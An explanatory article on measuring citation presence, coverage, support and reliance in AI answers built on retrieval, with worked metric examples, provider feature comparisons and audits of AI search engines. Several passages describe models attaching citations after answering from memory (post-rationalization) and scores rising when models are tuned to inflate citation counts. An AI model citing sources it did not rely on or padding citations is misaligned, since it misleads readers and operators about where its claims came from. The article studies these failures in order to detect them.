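# Citation presence and citation coverage as runtime checks on AI answers

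## What a citation in an AI answer can and cannot show

Many AI systems that answer questions attach citations, usually bracketed numbers, that link a sentence to a document. A reader can follow a citation and compare the sentence with its source. The company that runs the system can instead use a program to count the citations before the answer goes out, which takes much less work, and treat a high count as a sign that the answer is based on its sources. Whether that inference is sound depends on what a citation can show.

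Most AI answers with citations come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Without retrieval, a language model answers only from what it learned in training, which leaves out recent events and a company's private files. In RAG, a search component finds passages relevant to the user's question in a collection such as web pages, product manuals or case files. In the simplest arrangement, the system adds these passages to the model's input alongside the question, and the model writes its answer from both. Facebook introduced the method under this name in 2020, according to Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The model still has the knowledge it learned in training, and a reader can't tell from a finished sentence whether its content came from that knowledge or from the passages.

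RAG does not produce citations by itself. Developers have to add a mechanism for them, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers. Most of the studies they reviewed do this through instructions in the prompt. Generative search engines, which write an answer with citations above a list of links or in place of one, introduced the general public to AI answers that cite sources.

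For readers, the purpose of a citation is verifiability, a term that Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) took from Wikipedia's editors in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They hold that every statement about the outside world should have citations that fully support it, even "The Pope is Catholic", because models get obvious things wrong and readers differ in what they find obvious. They exempt only things like the system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

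Operators don't read each answer before the user does, and they have no reference answer to compare it with. They need a signal that a program can compute in the time a user is willing to wait. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that compares an answer with a set of source texts in under 500 milliseconds, fast enough for a chatbot to call it on every reply and filter out the bad ones. Counting citation markers takes even less computation. It needs only a few lines of code and no comparison of texts, so it is tempting to use the count instead of the comparison.

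### Six properties

"The answer is cited" can mean several things, which the table separates. A claim here is one statement about the world that a reader can check on its own, and a sentence may contain several claims.

| Property | What has to hold | What a checker has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The answer, or a sentence that needs one, carries a citation | The answer |
| Resolution | The citation points to a document that exists and that the system retrieved | The answer and the retrieval log |
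| Complete coverage | Every sentence or claim that needs a citation carries one | The answer, with a rule for which sentences need one |
| Support | The cited text, read on its own, bears out the claim | The claim and the cited text |
| Reliance | The cited passage causally influenced what the model wrote | The model's internals, or its behavior when the passage changes |
| Truth | The claim is correct | Evidence from outside the system |

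An example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) can be extended to cover all six. A user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves two documents. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife.

Suppose the model answers "Berlin" and cites document 7, but there is no document 7. The citation is present but does not resolve. Wallat and colleagues consider invented references relatively easy to spot, and a program can catch this one by looking up the document number.

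Next, the model cites document 1 for the capital and adds an uncited sentence about the city's population. The citation resolves, but coverage is incomplete because one of the two sentences that need a source has none.

If the answer drops the second sentence and cites document 2 for the capital, coverage is complete and the citation resolves, but document 2 contains no information about which city is the capital. A program that only counts markers and looks up document numbers would still give this answer a perfect score.

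If the model cites document 1 instead, the cited document supports the answer. But this fact appears very often in training data, so the model could have produced "Berlin" without either document and then cited a passage that seemed to fit. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The resulting text is identical to an answer that the model took from document 1.

Finally, if document 1 were an old West German brochure that gives the capital as Bonn, a model that follows its documents would write "Bonn" and cite the brochure. The claim would be false even though the source supports it and the model relied on that source.

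An answer can have one of the properties in the table without having the one before it. For example, the answer that cites document 7 is true, although its citation points to nothing. Wallat and colleagues also allow that a model may rely on a passage while writing but cite it for a statement the passage does not support. However, a citation must be present before it can resolve, and it must point to a real source before it can support a statement.

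### The "according to" test

People disagree about how much backing a source must give a statement to support it, so support needs a precise definition. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the one that much later work uses. A statement *s* is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if the system provides source passages *P* with it and a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". For example, "According to document 1, the capital of Germany is Berlin" passes this test, but the same sentence with document 2 fails, even though Berlin is the capital.

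Real answers are rarely so self-contained. No one can test "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to. Rashkin and colleagues therefore test a paraphrase that keeps its meaning without the surrounding conversation, which linguists call an explicature, such as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A source that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports this paraphrase even though it never states his age at the release, because the definition allows simple reasoning.

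It is less clear how much reasoning a judge may use to get from the source to the claim. The paper gives the hard case of a source that lists the running times of three films, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The addition is trivial, but the judge must also know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the figures refer to the theatrical versions. Two careful people could reasonably disagree about whether the source supports the claim, and using an automatic checker does not resolve that disagreement.

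Rashkin and colleagues had five annotators judge each item in two steps. The annotators first saw the answer without its source and marked whether they could understand it. They then saw the source and decided whether it fully supported all of the information in the answer. The order mattered because readers who have the source in view can fill gaps in a vague answer without noticing. Misleading wording, missing context or a slightly changed detail counted as failure. Liu and colleagues applied the same test to four search products in 2023 and found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences.

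A real, relevant source can still be too weak to support a claim as worded. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects such claims. In one, the passage reports that men *may* have been more susceptible to a historical plague, but the answer cites it for the flat statement that they were. In another, the source gives Ebola's basic reproduction number (the average number of people one patient infects) as around 1.5 to 2.0, but the answer cites it for exactly 2.0. A check for the presence of a citation passes every such claim because it doesn't compare the claim with the source.

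The test deliberately does not measure whether a claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures, so "According to the brochure, the capital of Germany is Bonn" passes if the brochure says so. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to ignore whether a claim was true, because a correct claim can still have a citation that does not support it.

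### Faithful citations

The "according to" test compares two texts. It cannot reach the question of where the model got its content, and for that Wallat and colleagues proposed a definition with three conditions. Let *s* be a statement the model generated and *A* the set of documents retrieved for it. A citation of document *a* for *s* is faithful if

- *a* belongs to *A*,
- *a* supports *s*, and
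- *a* had a causal impact on *s*.

In the table's terms, these are resolution, support and reliance. The definition leaves out coverage because it concerns one citation at a time. It also doesn't require the cited claim to be true, so the citation of the Bonn brochure counts as faithful.

Wallat and colleagues concede that the causal condition is abstract, and they derive two testable consequences from it. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write something different or reach the same statement another way, such as from its own memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should also stay the same. Wallat and colleagues planted phrases from a model's answer in other documents and found many violations of the second consequence.

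Van Dort and Heuss (2026) point out in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that comparing a claim with the text of its cited source can show whether the source could support the claim, but not whether it caused the model to make the claim. A model that names Kampala as the capital of Uganda may produce the same words from a document or from memory.

Verifiability, as Liu and colleagues define it, is met when a reader who follows the marker finds the claim in the source, whether or not the system relied on that source to write the answer. Human authors also look up references for things they already know. Wallat and colleagues argue that reliance still matters because documents in law and medicine are often too complex for such simple checking, so people end up trusting the citation as an account of how the answer was produced. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*,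 likewise call the marker "a promise about provenance".

Whether a model relied on the document it cites also matters when that document changes. A company that replaces an outdated policy document expects the answers to change with it. If the model has been answering from memory and adding citations afterward, the citations will look right until its memory and the document disagree. A careful reader checking one answer only needs to know that the cited document supports it. But when most of a system's answers go unchecked, reliance matters too, because it affects how the system will answer when given a new document.

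The word "faithfulness" can mislead here, because much RAG practice uses it for support alone. Ragas' *Faithfulness*, the documentation of a metric in a widely used evaluation toolkit, defines the score as the number of claims in the response that the retrieved context supports, divided by the total number of claims. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the same formula. The formula does not measure reliance. It also does not use the citations, since it compares claims with everything the system retrieved. The answer that credits Berlin's status as capital to the night-life document would score a perfect 1, because document 1 is also in the context. The same answer without citations would also score 1. Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 metrics in this literature and found the terminology inconsistent, so anyone using a dashboard should look up the formula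 behind each label.

### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

What a citation marker can show also depends on how the system added it. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, distinguish two procedures. In generation-time citation, the model writes the text and the markers together in one pass. In post-hoc citation, the model drafts the text first, and a second step adds or checks citations across the finished draft.

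Anthropic's citation feature for developers belongs to the first kind. The model writes citations in a standard format as it answers, and software then converts them into exact locations in the supplied documents. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* states that these citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. Checking that citations resolve on such a system will therefore almost never find a failure, and it provides little information. In the November 2026 version, Anthropic tells developers who extract data fields from a document to check that each field has at least one citation, since the interface does not guarantee this coverage.

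Google's grounding service takes a finished text and a set of source passages, splits the text into sentences, and attaches a citation to each sentence that the passages fully support. Given two accounts of the film *Titanic*, it leaves the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" without a citation, because the part about Pitt is wrong. It also exempts sentences such as "Here is what I found" from the check. An operator can raise a threshold to get fewer but stronger citations.

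The same count therefore means different things in the two designs. With generation-time citation, a sentence without a citation shows only that the model wrote no marker there. In Google's design, if a sentence that needed checking has no citation, the service compared it with the sources and didn't find support. A citation there indicates support, but only as reliably as the comparison does. It doesn't show that the writer relied on the source, because the service accepts any text, including prose by a person who never saw the passages.

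Wallat and colleagues call citations added by a later search unfaithful by design, because they do not reflect how the model produced the answer. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes another kind of post-hoc citation that does try to reflect this process by tracing a finished statement back through the model's hidden states or attention patterns, which requires a second stage of computation. Citations produced while the model writes can be faithful, but are not guaranteed to be. Van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of one small model and found that whether it added a citation marker depended heavily on the same name appearing in both the question and the document.

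Coverage also depends on when the system adds its citations. Saxena and colleagues compared post-hoc citation, added after the answer is written, with generation-time citation, added during writing. They measured coverage as the share of the reference citations that appear in the output, which differs from the coverage in the table above. On ALCE, a benchmark for cited question answering, their most advanced post-hoc method reached 75% and its generation-time counterpart 37%. On FEVER, a set of claims for fact-checking, post-hoc citation again had much higher coverage, 74% against 27%, but generation-time citation was more often correct, 94% against 75%. Nearly all of these runs used one model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, so the percentages will not transfer to larger models. With those models too, however, a jump in coverage after a redesign may reflect only a change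 in when the system adds citations.

An operator can check presence, resolution and coverage using only the answer and the system's own logs. Checking support requires a human reader or a second model, checking reliance requires repeated runs or access to the model's internals, and checking truth requires evidence that the system does not have. A failed citation check is informative because it means the reader has no working citation with which to verify the claim. A passed check is informative only if well-cited answers from that particular system also tend to be better supported. Operators need to measure whether this is true, and it can stop being true once developers tune the model to raise the citation count.

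## How to compute presence and coverage on a live answer

To measure citation coverage, a program splits an answer into sentences or claims, identifies which need a citation, finds the citation markers, and matches each marker to the text it covers. It then looks up the cited documents in the retrieval log and divides one count by another. Developers have to make a choice at each step, so two sensible programs can give the same answer very different scores.

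In an invented example, a customer asks an online bookshop's assistant about returns. The system retrieves four documents, numbered 1 to 4, and the model answers in one paragraph of eight sentences.

| Sentence | Needs a citation? | Document cited | In the retrieval log? | Does the document support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Here is what I found about returns. | No | None | | |
| Customers can return printed books within 30 days. | Yes | 1 | Yes | Yes |
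| The shop refunds the full price to the original card. | Yes | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds arrive within three days. | Yes | 3 | Yes | No, it gives three to five working days |
| Return postage is free. | Yes | 9 | No | |
| Customers cannot return e-books. | Yes | None | | |
| The shop does not refund gift cards. | Yes | None | | |
| Would you like to start a return? | No | None | | |

The answer contains citations, so it passes a presence check. Four of its eight sentences have a citation, so coverage is 50%. But the opening line and the closing question state no facts, and coverage of the six factual sentences is 4 of 6, or 67%. If only resolvable citations count, coverage falls to 3 of 6, or 50%, because the postage sentence cites document 9, which the system never retrieved. Supported coverage, the share of factual sentences that their cited sources fully support, is 2 of 6, or 33%. A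 dashboard that shows "coverage: 50%" for this answer could therefore mean the share of all sentences with a citation or the share of factual sentences with a resolvable one, and neither is the share of sentences that a reader could verify.

### Splitting the answer

Most programs count sentences, because sentence boundaries are easy to find. Liu and colleagues scored search engines this way, and Google Cloud's grounding service treats each sentence as a single claim. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically. ALCE also counts sentences, except when a question asks for a list, such as the films of the actress Gong Li, in which case each item counts as a statement.

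When coverage is measured by sentence, one citation marker can make a whole sentence look sourced. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The AI answers that in the novel *The Choice*, Gabby is in a coma for three months, with citations after "novel" and after the title but none after "three months". Sentence-level coverage is 100%, although the one fact the user asked for has no source.

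Counting claims would expose that gap, but a language model usually has to split the sentences into claims, which takes time and adds errors. Counting claims also changes the scores of answers that were fine. The bookshop's sentence about refunds contains two claims, that the shop refunds the full price and that the money goes to the original card, so the answer's six sentences contain seven claims. Coverage is 5 of 7 (71%) if the marker at the end of that sentence covers both claims, and 4 of 7 (57%) if it covers only the second.

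### Deciding what needs a citation

The denominator of every coverage score is the number of sentences or claims that need a citation. Liu and colleagues require a citation for every statement about the outside world. Under their annotator guidelines, even the claim that LeBron James took 261,960 breaths in February 2023 needs one, although no source is likely to confirm it. The guidelines exempt questions, commands, and statements inside an explicitly hypothetical scenario.

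The strict rule is easier to apply at runtime because the program does not have to identify which statements are obvious. However, it lowers the maximum coverage an answer can reach, since the retrieved documents may not contain the common knowledge included in the answer.

The guidelines exempt all sentences about "I" from needing a citation, so "The moon landing was staged" needs one but "I believe that the moon landing was staged" does not. In a live check, this rule would let a model exclude any claim from the count by adding a few words. It is safer for the program to ignore such openings and count the claim that follows. Words like "may" and "probably" should not exempt a sentence either, though they do change what the source has to support. The program can skip headings that state nothing, such as "Refund times", but should count those that make a claim, such as "Refunds take three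 days".

The annotators agreed on which sentences needed a citation in 94.6% of paired judgments, compared with 82% on whether a citation supported its statement. Deciding which sentences need a citation may be harder than the first figure suggests, because the annotation tool automatically marked every sentence with a citation as needing one. That rule keeps coverage from exceeding 100%, but it also means that adding citations to filler raises coverage. If the bookshop's model had added a citation to "Here is what I found about returns", coverage would have risen from 4 of 6 to 5 of 7.

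Gao and colleagues don't filter out sentences that need no citation. They found that almost every sentence the models wrote needed one, so a stray "I'm happy to help" counts as a failure. This does little harm with short factual answers but matters more for a chatty assistant. The metric published with LongCite, a pair of models trained to cite, has the opposite error because it gives the highest rating to statements that need no citation. The bookshop answer has two such sentences, so its coverage is 50% if they count as failures, 67% if the program leaves them out and 75% if they count as passes.

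In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had annotators read 1,200 answers from four models and decide where each statement came from. The annotators traced 87.0% of the statements to the retrieved passages, 9.3% to the model's reasoning from its own earlier statements, 3.1% to what the model had learned in training, and 0.6% to the user's question. Xu and colleagues excluded the last three groups, on the grounds that no retrieved passage could be cited for them.

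Excluding facts that come from the model's memory is reasonable when rating how well a model cites what it was given, but it does not suit a runtime check. One excluded statement gives the molecular formula of phenol, but the retrieved passages contain only its molar mass. An operator who wants to know whether answers are supported by their sources needs to find this kind of sentence, so facts from the model's memory should stay in the denominator and count as uncited.

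The model's own inferences are harder to classify. Another excluded statement concludes that an Oreo without its filling has 21.6 calories. A reader can verify this if the figures behind it have citations and the arithmetic is right. One workable rule counts the conclusion as needing a citation but lets it share the citations of the sentences it follows from. Exempting every sentence that starts with "therefore" would take less computation, but it would also exempt bad inferences.

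Coverage is undefined for a refusal. "I cannot find an answer from your documents" contains no sentences that need a citation, so its coverage is zero divided by zero. Reporting 0% would penalize the system for saying that it found nothing, and reporting 100% would reward it for never answering. The program should return "not applicable" and count refusals separately. Refusal rates can differ widely between systems. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, one search engine declined to answer 22.7% of queries, while the other three declined fewer than 0.5%.

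Some programs leave uncited sentences out of the denominator, so their coverage score can't detect missing citations. Xu and colleagues calculated citation quality both ways, on a scale from 0 to 1. LongCite-8B scored 0.846 over the statements that carried a citation, but only 0.559 over all statements that needed one. The top-ranked model also changed. GPT-4o led on cited statements (0.949 to Llama-3-70b's 0.926), while Llama-3-70b led on all statements that needed a citation (0.909 to GPT-4o's 0.898).

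Answer length explains part of this. In that comparison, models that wrote longer answers left a larger share of statements uncited (a correlation of 0.68). LongCite-8B wrote almost nine statements per answer and left 45% uncited, while GPT-4o wrote two and left 20% uncited. Coverage can therefore fall because users have started asking questions that need longer answers, so an operator comparing two periods should use answers of similar length.

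### Finding the markers and what they cover

Models write citations in several formats, and a program that recognizes only one will report zero coverage for a well-cited answer that uses another. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a parser for Markdown, the plain-text formatting that most models use. The parser first removes code blocks, where a number in brackets is often not a citation. It then looks for numbered references, footnotes, links and bare web addresses, and expands a range such as 1–3 into three citations. It doesn't use a language model, so it gives the same result every time it runs on the same answer.

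When several AI agents write a report together, a program also has to look up each reference number in the list it belongs to. According to the annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), each agent's research note has its own numbering, so reference 3 in one note and reference 3 in another can be different documents.

Once the program has found a marker, it must determine how much text the marker covers. Liu and colleagues used the narrowest common rule, which assigns a citation only to the sentence that contains it. They concede that a marker after two statements could apply to both or only to the second.

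Onweller and colleagues count a citation at the end of a passage as also covering the uncited sentences before it, because models often use one reference for several related claims. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, a test in which systems write the literature review of a research paper, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) accept sources cited within a set number of sentences on either side of the one being checked. They also treat the user's query as a source for every sentence, so a sentence that repeats what the user wrote can pass without a citation. The guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* require the widest search, in which annotators also check earlier paragraphs and the source list at the end.

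The bookshop answer shows how much this rule affects coverage. Its sentences about e-books and gift cards have no marker and come after the last citation, so the backward rule leaves coverage at 67%. If those two sentences came before the one about refund times, the backward rule would assign them document 3 and coverage would be 100%, with no new citation. In the original order, a window of one sentence on either side covers the e-book sentence (83%), and a window of two covers both (100%).

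Patel and colleagues use their window to check support, so a nearby source earns a sentence credit only if it supports that sentence. A plain count doesn't check support, so a wide window also credits sentences that just happen to be near a marker. For counting, it is better to instruct the model to put a marker on every factual sentence and then apply the narrow rule.

### Checking that citations resolve

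In a RAG system, this step should compare each cited document number with the log of what the system retrieved for that answer, not with the whole document collection. A company's archive may contain a document 9, but the model could not have read it if the search component did not pass it on.

Citations to the open web are less clear-cut. Onweller and colleagues score a link 1 if it returns readable content and 0 if it still does not after several retries. A link can therefore score 0 because the page does not exist, but also because of a paywall, a timeout or a site that blocks automated visitors. A missing page may mean that the model invented the address, but a timeout is hardly evidence of that.

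The checker in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has separate labels for a claim with no citation and for a citation without enough material to judge, and its instructions include the rule that "failed acquisition is not contradiction". A live check can make the same distinction by recording whether each citation resolved, failed or could not be tested. If the bookshop's postage citation had been a link that timed out, resolvable coverage would be a range from 50% to 67%. Where possible, the program should use the copy of the page that the search component fetched, since downloading it again is slow and the page may have changed.

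Looking up citations catches real failures. *MagTrace* (2026) tested a model on the magnetic properties of materials without letting it search the literature. For 25% of the findings that could be checked, none of the paper titles the model cited led to a paper in the databases. But a lookup also accepts citations to real papers that contradict the claim. Of the model's 122 citations to real papers with an abstract, 21 (17%) had an abstract that did so.

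Biomedical citations also often fail to fully support their claims, even when the sources are real. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations whose identifiers led to real papers or trials. An AI judge found that 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper.

### The formulas

With those decisions made, the program has to count six things in each answer:

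- *N*, the statements that need a citation
- *C*, those of the *N* that carry at least one citation
- *R*, those that carry at least one resolvable citation
- *S*, those that their cited sources, taken together, fully support
- *M*, the citations in the answer, counting a source again each time the answer cites it
- *P*, the citations that support the statement they are attached to

| Measure | Formula |
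|---|---|
| Presence | 1 if *M* is at least 1, otherwise 0 |
| Citation coverage | *C* / *N* |
| Resolvable coverage | *R* / *N* |
| Supported coverage (citation recall) | *S* / *N* |
| Citation precision | *P* / *M* |
| Citation F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) |

Across many answers, presence becomes a rate. Onweller and colleagues report the share of research queries for which each model produced valid citations, which ranged from 17% for Pixtral Large to 100% for five of the 14 models.

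If all the formulas use the same *N* and the same scope rule, *S* cannot exceed *R*, and *R* cannot exceed *C*. Supported coverage therefore cannot be higher than coverage. If an answer has 67% coverage, at least a third of its statements fail, but a reader can't tell from coverage alone how many of the others pass.

Low precision indicates irrelevant citations, and low recall indicates unsupported statements. Liu and colleagues imagine a system that cites every page on the internet after each statement. Its recall would be high, but its precision would be very low because most pages are irrelevant. A system that writes ten statements and cites only one of them, correctly, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower value, so this second system has an F1 of 18%. The bookshop answer has a precision of 2 of 4,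 a recall of 2 of 6 and an F1 of 40%.

Partial support complicates *P*. Suppose an answer states that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each claim. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do. Liu and colleagues count both citations. They count a partly supporting citation only if the statement's citations together give full support and no single one does so alone.

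Three short answers, each with three statements, illustrate the formulas. The coverage and F1 columns below are computed from the same examples.

| Citations on the three statements | Coverage | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 and 2 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/8 | 55% |
| 2, 1 and 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 44% |
| 3, 0 and 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 44% |

In the top row, the citations fully support every statement, but only three of the eight contribute to the score. Each statement has one good source, and a reader would have to open the other five citations to find out that they are padding. The other two answers have the same recall and precision, but one has twice the coverage because it also cites a source for the second statement. That source does not support the statement, so an operator who watched only coverage would wrongly prefer this answer.

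Other benchmarks use the same names for different formulas. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark that counts partial support toward precision but not toward recall, without the extra condition that Liu and colleagues impose. If a judge decided that document 3 partly supported the bookshop's sentence on refund times, precision would be 3 of 4 by that benchmark's formula and 2 of 4 by Liu and colleagues' formula.

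Coverage across several answers also depends on the averaging method. Suppose one answer has a single factual sentence, which is cited, and another has nine, all uncited. Averaging the two answers' coverage gives 50%, but pooling their sentences gives 10%. The average over answers describes what a typical user sees, while the pooled figure gives long answers more weight. A dashboard should state which figure it shows.

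### How ALCE automated the measures

Liu and colleagues relied on human judges for *S* and *P*. ALCE, by Gao and colleagues, replaced the judges with an 11-billion-parameter entailment model, a verifier trained to determine whether one text follows from another. It outputs 1 if the passage entails the statement and 0 if it does not.

To compute recall, ALCE joins all the passages a sentence cites and uses the model to check whether they entail the sentence. A sentence without citations scores 0. The answer's recall is the average of its sentence scores.

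To measure precision, ALCE looks for irrelevant citations. A citation is irrelevant if the cited passage does not support the sentence alone and the remaining passages still support it without that passage. Suppose a sentence cites passages 2, 4 and 5, which together support it. If passage 2 does not support the sentence alone, but passages 4 and 5 together do, the citation of passage 2 is irrelevant. The removal test makes sense only when the full set of passages supports the sentence, so every citation on an unsupported sentence scores 0. A sentence with three citations, the most that ALCE allows, can need seven runs of the model: one for the full set, three for single passages and three for the remaining pairs.

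ALCE's verdicts matched human ones in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision. Agreement is lower for precision because the entailment model cannot detect partial support. If passage 2 supports half of a sentence and passages 4 and 5 together support all of it, ALCE marks the citation of passage 2 as irrelevant, although a reader might find it useful. Human judges agreed with only 66.1% of ALCE's "irrelevant" verdicts, so a system that automatically deleted every citation flagged this way would be wrong about a third of the time.

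*ALiiCE* (2024) shows a related error with citations in the middle of a sentence. In its example, passage 3 supports both claims in a sentence and passage 4 supports only the second. Because ALCE checks the sentence as a whole, it marks the citation of passage 4 as redundant. *ALiiCE* also notes that several joined passages can be too long for the entailment model, so evidence may be cut off.

Good citation scores are also easy to get with bad answers. Gao and colleagues tested a system that returned the top search result word for word and cited it. Its citation recall and precision were both 99.4%, against 73.6% and 63.0% for ChatGPT. Returning only the first two sentences of that result scored 98.7% on both. ALCE exposes these shortcuts with two other measures. The full passage scored badly for fluency, and the two sentences contained far fewer of the correct answers (18.9% against ChatGPT's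 40.4%). But both measures compare the output with answers that people wrote in advance. A live system has no such answers, so it can compute ALCE's citation scores but can't use the other two measures to detect these shortcuts.

### What provider features guarantee

Several AI companies now return citations as structured data, which spares developers much of the parsing. The data may show only that a citation points to a real source, or it may include a judgment about whether the source supports the claim.

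Anthropic's citations feature guarantees that each citation's pointer is valid, so the developer doesn't have to check that it resolves. Each citation contains the quoted source text and its location, as a range of characters, pages or blocks. The developer still has to check whether the quoted text supports the claim, although having the exact passage makes that easier.

Coverage can still fail without an error message. Anthropic warns that if a prompt asks for only JSON, the request succeeds but the response may contain few or no citations. The model cannot cite scanned PDFs without readable text. It reads the title and background notes that a developer attaches to a document, but cannot cite them either. Counting citation markers detects a faulty configuration that a resolution check would miss.

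The response arrives in blocks of text that do not match sentence boundaries. In the sample response in Anthropic's documentation, a block such as "the grass is green" has a citation, while connecting words such as "and" form blocks without one. Four of the eight blocks have citations, so a program that counts blocks reports 50%. When joined, the blocks form three sentences and each has a citation, so coverage is 100%.

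Google Cloud's grounding check returns a support score from 0 to 1, which "loosely approximates" the share of claims that the supplied texts support. An answer about *Titanic* that names the right director but puts Brad Pitt in the cast scores 0.54. Developers can also request a score for each sentence. This is the closest of these features to supported coverage, but the score is a model's estimate and the citations can be wrong. In one of the documentation's examples, the sentence "It was released in 1997" gets a citation to a text that does not mention the release date, although the other supplied text does, and the whole answer scores 0.99.

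Gemini, Google's family of language models, links parts of its answers to web pages when it uses Google Search. Google's *GroundingMetadata* describes a confidence score for each link, but the list of scores is empty for Gemini 2.5 and later, and Google tells developers to ignore it. The newer interface, described in Google's *Grounding with Google Search*, has no such field. Each of its citations consists of a web address, a page title, and the start and end of the passage it covers in the answer. This is enough to compute coverage with a clear scope, but the developer has to obtain the page to check whether it supports the passage.

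Two differences between providers can make a count wrong when developers move a program from one to another. Anthropic counts positions in plain text in characters, while Google's grounding check and *GroundingMetadata* count them in bytes. An accented letter takes up more than one byte, so a program that confuses the two will gradually shift citations onto the wrong words in French or German text. The providers also use "cited text" differently. In Anthropic's data it is the passage from the source, but in Google's sample code for search it is the part of the answer that the citation covers. If developers reused a support check written for Anthropic's format on the sample code's output, it would compare each sentence with itself and pass every citation.

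## What audits of AI search found behind the citations

Between 2023 and 2026, several research groups collected answers from AI search products and checked the answers against the pages they cited. Between 11% and 97.5% of statements had no support, depending on the study and the product. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a statement, which pages they searched and how strictly they judged.

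### Four search engines in 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four generative search engines. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Thirty-four trained crowd workers judged the answers sentence by sentence. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences that needed them, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence.

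| Engine | Sentences fully supported | Citations that support their sentence | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat pulled the average down because it often made statements without any citation. The other three engines averaged 65%. A coverage count would have caught YouChat's missing citations, but it would not have shown that more than a quarter of Perplexity's citations did not support the sentences they were attached to.

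Annotators tended to rate the engines with more precise citations as less useful, with a correlation of -0.96 between citation precision and usefulness. But the correlation is based on four engines, whose usefulness ratings differ by only 0.28 points on a five-point scale, so a fifth engine could have changed it a lot.

Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains the pattern, because copied text almost always has support even when it doesn't answer the question. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Bing Chat had the wording closest to its sources and the highest precision. Perplexity's wording was the furthest from its sources, but its precision was still higher than YouChat's, so copying can't be the whole explanation. User ratings are a poor substitute for a citation check, since the engine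 that people found most useful had by far the fewest supported sentences.

The engines' citations fully supported 63.4% of sentences when the question had a short answer in Wikipedia, but only 44.3% when it was one of the Oxford essay questions. Liu and colleagues think that when a search finds no page with a direct answer, the engine adds statements that no page supports.

### AI Overviews on trending searches

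Google now shows many users an AI Overview, a generated summary with citations, above its ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the overviews into single factual claims and compare each claim with the full text of the pages the overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% were unsupported. The last three rows of the table add up to that figure, apart from rounding.

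| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler's first Oscar was for the screenplay of *Sinners*, as a cited page confirms |
| Vague support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars should end at about 10:30 p.m., but the cited page gives that time for 2025 |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS, which no cited page mentions |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a cited page describes a loop around it without entering orbit |
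| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024, but the cited pages disagree on the year |

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery count a claim as supported even when the support is vague. A strict judge using the "according to" test would probably reject the Oscars claim. If all the vaguely supported claims failed, the unsupported share would rise to 15.4%.

All 7,583 overviews had at least one citation, and half had eight or more, so a presence check would have passed them all. But 58% of the overviews the researchers could verify contained at least one unsupported claim, and 64 of those had no supported claims.

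Some of the 11.0% comes from the study's method rather than from Google. In the Climate category, only 48% of claims had support, because the overviews took temperatures and forecasts from Google's live weather data. The cited weather pages had changed by the time the researchers' crawler read them, often hours or days later. Google may have reported the right values, but a user who opened the pages later wouldn't have found them either. Climate supplied only 128 of the overviews, so this has little effect on the total.

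Social media and video sites matter more, because the crawler did not read them and they made up about 14% of the citations. If every omitted or contradicted claim in an overview that cites such a site were supported by that site, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, so the true figure probably lies between 5.3% and 11.0% by this study's standard of support. The researchers also compared 100 of Grok's verdicts with human ones and found two disagreements, both cases where Grok had been too lenient.

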